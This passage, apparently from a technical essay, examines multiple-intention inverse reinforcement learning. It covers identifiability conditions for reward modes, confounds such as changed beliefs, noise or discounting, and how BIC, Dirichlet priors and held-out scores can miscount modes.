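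A third decision supplies the missing equation. Call the two unknown probabilities x₁ and x₂. They are the solutions of some quadratic equation x² = bx − c. If we average this equation over the population, and then do the same after multiplying it by x, we get two equations that contain only observed frequencies:

0.41 = 0.5b − c

0.365 = 0.41b − 0.5c

These give b = 1 and c = 0.09, and the solutions of x² = x − 0.09 are 0.9 and 0.1. Since the average is 0.5, the groups must be equal in size.

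The same counting works for any number of modes. K modes have K probabilities and K − 1 independent shares, or 2K − 1 unknowns, and n repeated decisions give n independent frequencies, so we need at least 2K − 1 decisions per trajectory. Teicher proved in 1963 that this number is also sufficient, as *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) recounts. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) shows that 2K − 1 observations are enough for any kind of observation, including choices among many options, and that some mixtures need that many.

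The rule assumes that we know K, or at least an upper limit on it. The three-mode population in the last row of the table matches the true population exactly with three decisions, and only a fourth separates them. Vandermeulen and Scott prove that, in general, 2K observations are needed to exclude mixtures with any other number of modes. A data set with ten repeated decisions per trajectory could therefore confirm up to five modes, and more trajectories of the same length would not raise that limit.

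### When decisions differ

Real trajectories rarely consist of one decision repeated. A driver meets lorries, junctions and traffic lights, and the modes may differ more at some of these than at others. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) finds the same threshold of 2K − 1 for decisions of different kinds, provided that each decision separates all the modes. With fewer decisions, some mixtures cannot be identified.

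But those problem cases are rare. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, require only generic identifiability, which allows exceptions so special that a random choice of probabilities would never hit one. They prove that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 different two-way decisions are enough for K modes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For eight modes, seven decisions are enough instead of fifteen. Using different decisions helps because each can split the modes in a new way, whereas repeating one decision always puts them in the same order.

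Having more options per decision also helps identify the modes. According to Vandermeulen and Scott, three repeated decisions identify any number of modes if no mode's choice probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. This condition can hold for at most two modes when there are two options, but could hold for ten with ten options.

Even one decision per trajectory may be enough to identify the modes if something observable varies between trajectories. Suppose that lorries travel at different speeds and that, in each mode, the log-odds of overtaking are linear in the lorry's speed. Each mode then gives an S-shaped curve of overtaking against speed, and a blend of two such curves generally has a different shape. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) reports a theorem that q different values of such a variable are enough to identify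 up to √(q + 2) − 1 modes. Fourteen speeds would be enough for three modes, and a hundred for nine. But the evidence for several modes comes from the assumed shape of the curve. If a single driver's log-odds were not linear in speed, the method could produce two modes where there is one.

In dynamic choice problems, earlier decisions also affect which decisions come later. Kasahara and Shimotsu studied mixtures of this kind in *Nonparametric identification of finite mixture models of dynamic discrete choices* (2009). In multiple-intention IRL, the learner can use the transition rule to separate how the mode affects the driver's choices from how the road affects what the driver meets next. Long trajectories then usually contain more than enough decisions to satisfy the 2K − 1 rule, which matters most for short episodes, such as a clinic visit with one treatment decision.

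Whichever rule applies, the data identify only each mode's policy and its share of the trajectories. Two modes whose rewards differ only by shaping have the same policy, so they count as one however long the trajectories are.

### Modes that change along the way

If the mode can switch within a trajectory, its persistence is essential for detecting the separate modes. Suppose one demonstrator faces the left-right choice repeatedly and keeps the same mode from one choice to the next with probability 0.95. Two consecutive choices are then both to the left 39 per cent of the time. If the mode is instead redrawn at random before every choice, the figure is 25 per cent, and the whole record looks like tosses of a fair coin, so even an endless record would not reveal that there are two modes.

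Allman and colleagues prove that such random redrawing is an exception. Their theorem covers hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved mode follows a Markov chain and each observation depends only on the current mode. With K modes and two possible observations, the probabilities of all sequences of 2K − 1 consecutive observations generically determine both the chain and the behaviour in each mode. For three modes, this means sequences of five, but sequences of three are enough if there are four possible observations. These probabilities could be estimated from one very long trajectory, since it contains many short sequences.

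The theorem does not quite cover HIQL or SWIRL, because a mouse's next move depends on its position as well as its mode, and its position depends on its earlier moves. At the time, Allman and colleagues knew of no identifiability results for models in which the observed sequence depends on its own past in this way. They also assume that K is known. Their result makes it plausible, but does not prove, that persistent modes with distinct policies are identifiable in switching models.

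Michini and How's method ignores the order of the steps, so if the data were a single choice repeated many times, it could not distinguish a demonstrator with two modes from one who is indifferent between the options. It relies instead on each mode having a single subgoal, which links the choices made in different places.

### Rewards that can change at every step

Without any limit on how the reward changes, the problem has no useful answer. Let πₜ be the demonstrator's policy at step t. For any choice of values vₜ, with v equal to 0 after the last step, the following reward explains the behaviour:

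rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) vₜ₊₁(s′)

The simplest choice is to set every vₜ to 0, which makes the reward for each action the logarithm of its probability. If the driver overtakes the first lorry with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12, the reward for overtaking is −0.13 the first time and −2.12 the second. These rewards only restate the driver's action probabilities, and the same method works for any behaviour.

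A reward that stays the same at every step is much harder to fit. On a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 steps, a policy that can change at every step has 5,000 independent probabilities. A reward that can also change at every step has 6,250 values, so it can match any such policy with 1,250 values left free. A constant reward has only 125 values and cannot match most policies.

When a constant reward does fit, even one environment can be enough to identify it. Near the end of an episode, the policy changes because less time remains, although the reward stays the same. These changes help to separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later, much as a second discount factor would. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant, provided that we know the reward for the final state and that the demonstrator can reach every state by sufficiently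 varied routes.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses this rigidity to find the explanation with the fewest switches. Its algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as some constant reward can explain the policy throughout. When no constant reward fits, it records a switch and starts a new interval. No valid division can have its last switch earlier than the algorithm's, and the same holds for each switch before it, so none has fewer switches. The choice of reward for an interval doesn't affect how far back the interval before it can extend, because shaping can compensate for the difference.

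In a test on the 25-square grid with ten random sets of rewards, each with five switches, the algorithm found every switch when it had the exact policy. It needed about eight million simulated trajectories to do as well from samples, and with 200,000 it found about one switch on average.

The smallest number of switches that could explain the behaviour may not be the actual number. The algorithm would miss a change in the demonstrator's goal if the same constant reward could still explain the policy after the change. Like DIRL, the algorithm also assumes that all trajectories switch at the same steps. If they don't, it might need many switches to explain the average behaviour.

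The model also assumes that the demonstrator knows from the start when the rewards will change, whereas HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM assume that the demonstrator never expects a change. The number of switches does not depend on which assumption is right. If a cancelled meeting comes as a surprise at the same point on every trip, the driver's earlier behaviour still fits a constant reward, so the algorithm can place the switch correctly. But it will assume the driver planned for the cancellation and adjust the earlier reward to compensate, so the reward map before the switch can be misleading.

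For rewards that drift, the same paper uses a different preference, for rewards built from few maps. It assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps, as in DIRL, but lets the weights change in any way. If we write the rewards for each step as a column of a table, the number of maps needed is the rank of that table. Minimizing the rank is too hard, so the method minimizes the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute. The recovered rewards transferred well to a grid with new barriers, where the log-likelihood of the true demonstrator's behaviour was −1.252 under the recovered rewards, −1.250 under the true reward and −1.355 under DIRL's. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a guarantee of such transfer from behaviour alone, so the success depends on the true reward having the simple structure that the method is designed to find, as it did in this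 simulation, with one map for home and one for water.

Even a correct rank does not determine the maps. For example, 3 times the home map plus the water map equals 2 times their sum plus their difference (home minus water). Both descriptions give the same reward at every step, and so the same behaviour. To compare the recovered maps with the true ones, the researchers first had to rotate the recovered maps to match, which is possible only in a simulation, where the true maps are known. With a real mouse, calling one map "water" requires a reason from outside the data to prefer that description.

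## What else can look like a change of values?

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator plans with the learner's transition rule, sees the same state as the learner, and keeps β and γ constant. Most multiple-intention models make the same assumptions and let only the reward function differ between modes. If something else about the demonstrator changes, such a model can fit the new behaviour only by adding a mode.

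### A change of belief

Suppose a mouse faces two doors, and food worth 4 is always behind the left one. A mouse that doesn't know this gives each door an expected value of 2 and, with β = 1, tries each half the time. Once it is 95 per cent sure that the food is behind the left door, the expected values are 3.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right, and it goes left 97 per cent of the time. Food is worth as much to it as before, but a model fitted only to the mouse's position would find two modes, one with equal rewards for the two doors and one with a much higher reward for the left door.

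The error arises because the mouse plans with its own beliefs about where each action leads. If we write these beliefs as T̂, its Q-values are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s,a,s′) V(s′)

A learner that uses the true T instead will attribute the difference to r.

A demonstrator can also know something that the learner never sees. In their tiger-and-treasure example, Vuorio and colleagues give the treasure a reward of 10 and the tiger −100. To a learner that can't see where the tiger is, the expert seems to pick doors at random. A learner that copied this would average −45, before discounting. An agent that first listened for the tiger, with a penalty of 1, and heard perfectly would earn 9. The expert never needs to listen, so its demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening.

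Beliefs usually change after new information. If the mouse starts going left just after finding food there, learning is a natural explanation. The timing is not conclusive, though, because eating the food also makes the mouse less hungry.

### A port that runs dry

In the maze where the port gives water at most once every 90 seconds, a model without memory may need a new mode each time the mouse leaves the port, even if the mouse is still thirsty and leaves only because the port is empty.

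Adding the time since the last drink to the state would let a single reward function explain both why a mouse visits the port and why it leaves. Recording that time in ten-second steps up to 90 seconds would turn 127 positions into 1,270 states. SWIRL's memory of the last two positions can fail to capture this time, because a mouse that arrives 40 seconds after its last drink may have the same last two positions as one that arrives after 100 seconds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* partly makes up for this by letting switching depend on position, on the grounds that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again.

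If the mouse becomes thirsty again, it values water more, and it is fair to describe this as a new mode. An empty port changes only what the mouse can get. Both changes depend on the time since the last drink, so they are easy to confuse.

### Choosing less reliably

The Boltzmann policy multiplies every Q-value by β, so dividing β by four has the same effect on behaviour as dividing every reward by four.

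If tiredness lowers the hurried driver's β from 1 to 0.25, the probability of overtaking falls from 88 to 62 per cent. A model that fixes β at 1, as HIQL does, would produce a second mode in which overtaking is worth only half a unit more than staying behind, rather than two units, so the driver would seem to have almost stopped caring. A "disengaged" mode with a nearly flat reward map may likewise reflect the old reward function, pursued less reliably.

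We can check this by comparing the two reward functions. If only β has changed, one should be a scaled-down copy of the other, up to shaping. With HIQL's ordinary maximum, Q-value gaps of 2, 1 and −3 would become 0.5, 0.25 and −0.75. If a mouse had lost interest only in water, the gaps would shrink only where its choice affects whether it gets water.

The check can fail when the noise takes another form. Suppose the demonstrator picks at random between two actions one time in five and otherwise follows the Boltzmann policy. Fitting a pure Boltzmann model would then turn true gaps of 6 and 1 into estimates of 2.2 and 0.8. The gaps shrink by different factors, so the estimates aren't a scaled-down copy of the true gaps, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

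*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that assuming the wrong β does not affect how the inferred reward function ranks policies. No other mistake about the demonstrator is safe under the Boltzmann model if the whole ranking must be right. If we only need to know which policies are best, it is enough that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The demonstrator who picks at random one time in five meets this condition, so we would still infer the best policies correctly.

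### A shorter planning horizon

Suppose a mouse can take a small drop of water now, worth 3, or walk ten steps to a large drop worth 6. With γ = 0.95, the large drop is worth 3.6 at the start, and the mouse chooses it 64 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 0.6, and the mouse takes the small drop 91 per cent of the time. A model that keeps γ at 0.95 would fit this change by lowering the reward for the large drop from 6 to 1.1.

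When each mode has its own unrestricted reward function, behaviour in one environment cannot rule out a change in the discount factor, γ. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function for any policy at any discount factor, so a change of reward can always produce the same behaviour as a change of γ.

Experts who share the same values can appear to have different ones if they discount the future differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. In its intensive care example, some physicians take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. These physicians may value the same outcomes as their colleagues but give more weight to the immediate ones, yet a mixture model would assign them a separate reward function.

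Yao and colleagues tried discount factors at intervals of 0.01 to see how often a wrong set could explain the experts' behaviour. The reward could depend only on the state, and the learner knew each expert's exact policy. In a small test environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that reproduced both policies. About 40 per cent of these reward functions generalized badly to new tasks. With three experts, in this environment and two others, only the true discount factors could reproduce the policies. Each expert adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state, so a few experts can be enough to rule out every wrong set of discount factors.

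This suggests a test for multiple-intention models. If one reward function with three different discount factors reproduces three fitted modes, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the demonstrator may only have become more or less patient. A match with only two modes could easily be a coincidence. No match will be exact on real data, because the learner has only estimates of the policies. Yao and colleagues leave open the case where both the rewards and the horizons vary.

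A demonstrator's preferences can even reverse while the reward function and the way of discounting both stay the same. Experiments suggest that people often discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the results is worth

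−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home. After the purchase, exercising and enjoying the results is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who doesn't foresee this will buy the membership and never exercise. A switching model could explain the two decisions with a fitness mode followed by a home mode.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) explain that hyperbolic discounting can be the best response to a constant but unknown risk of losing the reward. Every minute without a loss is evidence that the risk is low. For example, someone might begin by expecting a 0.2 risk per minute and lower this to 0.1 after ten minutes. The apparent change in patience is then a change of belief. Schultheis and colleagues also show how to estimate the discount function from decisions, and they tested the method on two simulated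 problems.

### Preferences or irrationality?

In each of these cases, the demonstrator keeps the same reward function but turns it into behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we can separate the reward function from this process at all. They define a planner p as a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's rationality, biases and mistakes. Unlimited observation reveals the policy p(R), but we still have to work out p and R separately.

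Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a change of values from a change in planning. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

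- The demonstrator wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes, and its planner maximizes immediate reward.
- The demonstrator gets a reward of −1 for whatever action π takes, and its planner minimizes immediate reward.

Each of the absurd explanations needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much simpler than π itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces π. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs in any explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone who wants to be rich from someone who wants to be poor and systematically fails.

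Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They state this claim as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. I don't think the problem depends on it, since simplicity couldn't pick out the sensible explanation even if the absurd ones were equally complex.

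For multiple-intention IRL, this means that behaviour alone cannot show that a person has more than one reward function, because a single one can explain any number of modes if the planner can differ between them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person who follows one policy normally and another after someone has manipulated them, for example with propaganda or drugs. Two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. In one, the person is rational in both situations and has a different reward in each. In the other, the reward stays the same and the manipulation stops the person from acting on it.

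Our driver could be a milder case. The driver may value speed more on meeting days, or may always prefer safety but panic when late. We cannot tell these accounts apart by held-out log-likelihood. The difference still matters for a driving assistant, which should help the driver overtake if the driver values speed more and discourage overtaking if the driver is panicking. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, instead compares such cases to two physical theories that make identical predictions, where it makes no practical difference which one we use.

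### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward function or as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about each other's irrationality, so people must already share such assumptions. HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM make the strong assumption that the demonstrator plans the same way in every mode. A weaker assumption could allow β and γ to vary between modes but rule out planners that ignore or reverse the reward. This would exclude the absurd explanations but leave changes in noise and planning horizon as possible explanations.

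Another option is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps but ran into significant practical challenges.

It also helps to observe the demonstrator when we know what it knows. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he does have them. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which one she has, if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

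We could measure the belief more directly by asking Alice what she thinks Bob holds, or by inspecting how she decides. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it uses Bob's behaviour and calls when she expects to lose, she wants him to win. But inspection only works if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, and that is much harder to work out for a brain than for a readable program.

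### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a real demonstrator will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next. At this distance the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true for any error in the transition rule.

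Scaling up the earlier shaping example shows how this can happen. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −900 for overtaking and 100 for every later step on the clear road still cancel out. A learner that assumes this discount factor could therefore infer those rewards for a driver who is indifferent. If the driver's true discount factor is 0.89, the later rewards add up to about 809 after discounting, so overtaking is worth about 91 less than staying behind under the inferred rewards.

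Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate prove that two almost identical policies can come from reward functions at a distance close to 1. For example, two drivers who overtake 50.25 and 49.75 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but the first slightly prefers overtaking and the second slightly prefers staying behind, so their reward functions rank the two actions in opposite orders. When a mode is nearly indifferent between two actions, its behaviour is therefore poor evidence of which one it prefers.

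These theorems describe the worst case among all reward functions that fit. Restricting the possible reward functions can remove the bad cases. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But the restriction must still allow the true reward function, and that is hard to check. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors, but that improving the model reduces them.

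Restricting the reward function can also create extra modes. If the reward can depend only on position, a wrong discount factor γ may leave some of the behaviour unexplained. Adding a second mode can then improve the fit even though the agent's policy never changed.

### What to record and what to test

Researchers can rule out many cases of missing state by keeping better records. If they log when the port last gave water, and one reward function then predicts the visits as well as two modes did, they no longer need the second mode. They can also record what the mouse has found behind each door, though they must then assume how it learns from what it finds. Using glass doors would avoid that assumption.

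A mouse's thirst and whether the port is empty both depend on the time since the last drink, so it takes an experiment to separate their effects. The experimenter could shorten the port's delay from 90 seconds to 30. A mouse that left only because the port was empty should learn to return sooner, while one that left because it had drunk enough should not.

The experimenter could test for a shorter planning horizon by moving the large drop of water from ten steps away to two. A mouse with γ = 0.8 that still values the drop at 6 would then choose it 70 per cent of the time, whereas a mouse with γ = 0.95 that values it at only 1.1 would choose it 12 per cent of the time. The test works only if moving the drop doesn't change the mouse's mode.

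Offering a disengaged mouse a choice between two foods could show whether it has lost interest only in water or has become less reliable in general. If it is less reliable in general, no choice experiment can distinguish wanting everything less from choosing less carefully, because the mouse's choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward.

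## How many contexts can a data set support?

A researcher who has recorded everything that matters still has to decide how many modes to fit. Under the 2K − 1 rule, the length of the trajectories limits how many modes could be identified, even with unlimited trajectories. A real data set often supports fewer, because the learner needs enough decisions from each mode to estimate its policy. Researchers can't choose the number by the log-likelihood of the fitted data, since it never gets worse when the model gains a mode. They therefore penalize larger models, test models on held-out behaviour, or use a prior over the number of modes.

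### The price of another mode

The most common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, give it as

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

where L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, p is its number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the lowest BIC wins, so a new mode has to raise log L by at least ½ log n for each parameter it adds. Roughly speaking, n observations can distinguish about √n values of a parameter, and picking the best of √n values after seeing the data is worth log √n, or ½ log n.

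Take the maze with 127 positions and four actions. A new mode needs three free probabilities in each position, or 381 in total. We can measure the gain in nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. With 4,000 decisions, log n is 8.29, so the mode must gain

381 × 8.29 / 2 ≈ 1,580 nats

or 0.40 nats per decision. That means making the recorded moves about 1.5 times as probable on average. With 119,000 decisions the total rises to about 2,230 nats, but this is only 0.02 per decision, so the moves need to become just 2 per cent more probable. A mode that BIC rejects in the small data set can easily pass in the large one, although the animal is the same. Zhu and colleagues, who had about 4,000 decisions from thirsty mice in this maze, found the lowest BIC at two modes.

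These figures depend on what we count. If the recorded routes cover only 40 positions, the data contain no information about the other 87. A count of 120 probabilities would then be fairer, and the penalty with 4,000 decisions would fall to 0.12 nats. Whether n should be the number of decisions or the number of trajectories is also debatable, since decisions within a trajectory are not independent. The 119,000 decisions come from 238 trajectories, and using n = 238 would more than halve the penalty.

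The same arithmetic applies when the learner observes the context. If 119,000 decisions were spread evenly over the 1,024 contexts in the earlier example, each context would get about 116. That is fewer than the maze's 127 positions, and far too few to estimate a separate policy for each context. With a bilinear reward, each context feature adds only 127 weights, one per position, and must improve the log-likelihood by about 0.006 nats per decision to justify them.

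### How long must a mode last?

A mode must also last long enough for the learner to notice it. Suppose the demonstrator keeps choosing between two actions. In the old mode it picks each half the time, and in the new mode it picks one of them 80 per cent of the time. While the new mode is active, the favoured action adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats of evidence for it, and the other action subtracts 0.92. On average, each decision yields

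0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 nats

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is about 16 decisions. The driver's hurried and relaxed modes differ much more, so each lorry provides 1.5 nats and two lorries are enough.

A switching model needs more evidence than this because its prior makes switches unlikely. If each mode continues with probability 0.95, a visit to the new mode requires one switch to enter and another to leave, which makes the visit 361 times less probable than no visit. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a visit then takes about 46 decisions, or somewhat fewer if we allow for uncertainty about when the visit began and ended. But a mode with this persistence lasts only 20 steps on average, so the model would miss many real visits.

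So far we have assumed that the learner already knows both policies. If it has to estimate the new one, adding the mode must also raise the log-likelihood enough to offset the BIC penalty. At 0.19 nats per decision, gaining 1,580 nats takes about 8,200 decisions, more than twice as many as the small data set contains. In the large data set, the mode would have to be active for about 11,600 decisions, or a tenth of the recording, so BIC can reject a real mode that is active less often than that.

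### Extra modes that make up for a wrong model

BIC can also select too many modes. Its justification assumes that one of the candidate models is true or close to it. Pohle and colleagues tested what happens when none is, using hidden Markov models of how far an animal moves at each step. These models contain no rewards, but their hidden states follow the same kind of Markov chain as HIQL's modes.

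The simulated animals always had two states. In each test, Pohle and colleagues added one feature that the fitted model left out, generated 100 data sets of 5,000 steps, and fitted models with two to five states. They compared BIC with two other criteria. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces the log n in BIC with 2, so its penalty per parameter does not grow with the size of the data set. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) uses the joint likelihood of the data and the most probable sequence of states, which favours states that are easy to tell apart. The table shows how often each criterion correctly selected two states.

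| What the fitted model left out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Unusually long steps in one state | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| A daily rhythm in switching | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| State durations that don't fit a Markov chain | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
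| Step lengths that drift within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |

All the errors were overestimates of the number of states. The extra states account for structure that the model lacks. ICL seems to correct this here, but it gives too few states when the real ones resemble each other. In two further tests with three overlapping states, ICL gave only two states in 64 and 62 per cent of data sets, while BIC gave three in 98 and 100 per cent.

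Several of these gaps are likely in multiple-intention IRL. Researchers pool recordings from ten mice that may differ, and how long thirst lasts depends on when the mouse last drank. HIQL can fit any choice probabilities in each position, so it has no direct counterpart to the problem of unusually long steps. But it assumes that those probabilities stay constant within a mode and are the same for every animal.

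Pohle and colleagues also analysed 25,103 hourly locations of a female muskox in Greenland. Biologists expected three or four states, such as resting, feeding and moving. AIC and BIC were lowest at nine states, the most they tried. The five-state model had two states in which the animal hardly moved, with average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's location error was about 10 metres, so the difference between these two states may reflect only changes in measurement error. The models also left out the animal's daily rhythm, another likely source of extra states.

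Psychologists have had the same argument about growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how a measure such as a test score changes over the years. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed in 2003 that a single population can appear to contain several classes if its scores are not normally distributed, because a sum of two normal curves can fit a lopsided curve better than one normal curve can. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* explains that researchers use these models both to find real subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions. The classes deserve an interpretation only when they are real subgroups, but researchers choose the number of classes with the same statistics in both cases.

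*Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén's reply to Bauer and Curran, proposes checking classes against subject knowledge as well as with new statistical tests. Its example is whether poor progress in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. This is a sensible check of whether the classes are useful, but it cannot show that they are separate, because progress that varied smoothly across students could also predict dropping out.

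The driver's choices can mislead us in the same way. Suppose the driver meets ten lorries a day, and the probability of overtaking varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so there are no separate modes. Adding a second mode to the model still improves the fit by about 0.96 nats per day, a third by another 0.11 and a fourth by about 0.01. Each new mode adds two parameters, its probability of overtaking and its share of the days, so BIC favours it only if it improves the fit by more than log n nats in total over n days. On average, BIC would be lowest at two modes for the first month, at three from about day 33, and at four from about day 600. The number of modes selected would keep growing as more days were recorded. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* recommends acknowledging that classes from some of these models may represent variation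 between individuals and not just distinct types.

### Why a prior does not settle the number

The Dirichlet process in Choi and Kim's method still builds in an assumption about K, although K does not have to be fixed in advance. Under this prior, the expected number of modes grows with the logarithm of the number of trajectories. With α = 1, it is about three for 12 trajectories and about six for 238.

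More data does not correct this. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that even if the data come from a fixed number of groups and the model describes each group perfectly, the probability of the true number does not converge to 1 as the data set grows. Their theorem covers essentially all discrete distributions, so it is relevant to choices among actions as well as to continuous measurements.

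Surprisingly, the growing expectation is not the main cause. Miller and Harrison trace the problem to the group sizes that the prior favours. Given two groups among n trajectories, the prior probability of sizes a and n − a is proportional to

1 / (a(n − a))

If 100 trajectories are split into two groups, the prior probability that one group contains a single trajectory is about 20 per cent, while the probability of an even split is 0.4 per cent. Splitting off one more trajectory therefore lowers the prior probability only slightly, and it need not make the data much less likely. In simulated data with four real groups, Miller and Harrison often found four large groups and a few tiny extra ones.

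Many researchers ignore the tiny groups. Miller and Harrison leave open whether this gives the right number of groups as the data set grows, and ignoring them could also remove a real mode that rarely occurs. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the inconsistency result to other priors.

The standard remedy is to put a prior on K. With enough data, this finds the true number if the model of each group is exactly right. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the probability of every finite K goes to zero as the data grow. This happens because the difference between the true distribution and the best fit with K groups eventually becomes detectable, and only more groups can reduce it. If the researcher sets a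 maximum K, the estimate typically ends up at that maximum.

Cai and colleagues simulated two normally distributed groups and drew 1 per cent of the data from a distribution with a different shape. The estimated number of groups still rose with the amount of data. They also tested the model on gene measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types, which would have suggested that the method worked, but it exceeded that number as they added more cells.

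The theorem does not apply unchanged to short trajectories of discrete choices. Six modes can reproduce any spread of preferences over ten repeated two-way decisions, so K would stop rising at six in the lorry example. Trajectories of 500 steps allow far more modes than anyone could interpret.

### Scores that keep rising

Researchers can also choose the K with the highest held-out log-likelihood. Extra modes that fit only chance patterns in the training data should lower this score.

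In practice the score may peak at too high a K, or not at all. Pohle and colleagues note that cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test on different parts of the data, is equivalent to AIC in large samples. Even when the model left nothing out, AIC gave the correct number of states in only 37 per cent of their data sets. If the model leaves out some structure in the behaviour, that structure also appears in the held-out trajectories. A mode that captures an unrecorded daily rhythm will therefore predict new behaviour better without representing another set of values.

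Sheng and colleagues report held-out scores for PRISM with one to six modes, on the maze recordings and on videos of a robot arm. The table also shows each score's gain over the one-mode score, with log K for comparison.

| K | Maze score | Maze gain | Robot score | Robot gain | log K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | – | −2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.11 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.22 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
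| 4 | −0.59 | 0.28 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.32 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.35 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The paper does not state the units, but the values make sense as nats per decision. Random guessing would score −1.39 with the maze's four actions and −3.47 with the robot's 32, and one mode scores higher in both cases. If the units are nats per decision, going from one mode to six raises the typical probability of a recorded action from 0.42 to 0.59 in the maze and from 0.08 to 0.44 for the robot.

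Neither score peaks. In the maze, the fifth mode adds 0.04 nats and the sixth adds 0.024. Both gains exceed the BIC penalty of 0.019 for a mode's choice probabilities with 119,000 decisions, so BIC would have favored adding both modes. Sheng and colleagues chose K by interpretability. They used three modes for the maze, where the task had two obvious goals and the gains slowed from the fourth mode on. They used four for the robot because further modes produced segments too brief to name.

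A more basic problem with these scores is that PRISM's network could copy the current action from its input. If a mouse chose among four actions at random, we could fit four modes that each always take a different action, and let the network put all its weight on the mode that matches the action it has just received. Every recorded action would then have a probability of 1, and the score would be 0, the best possible. One mode would score −1.39, two −0.69 and three −0.35, so the score would rise steadily with K even though the mouse has no preferences.

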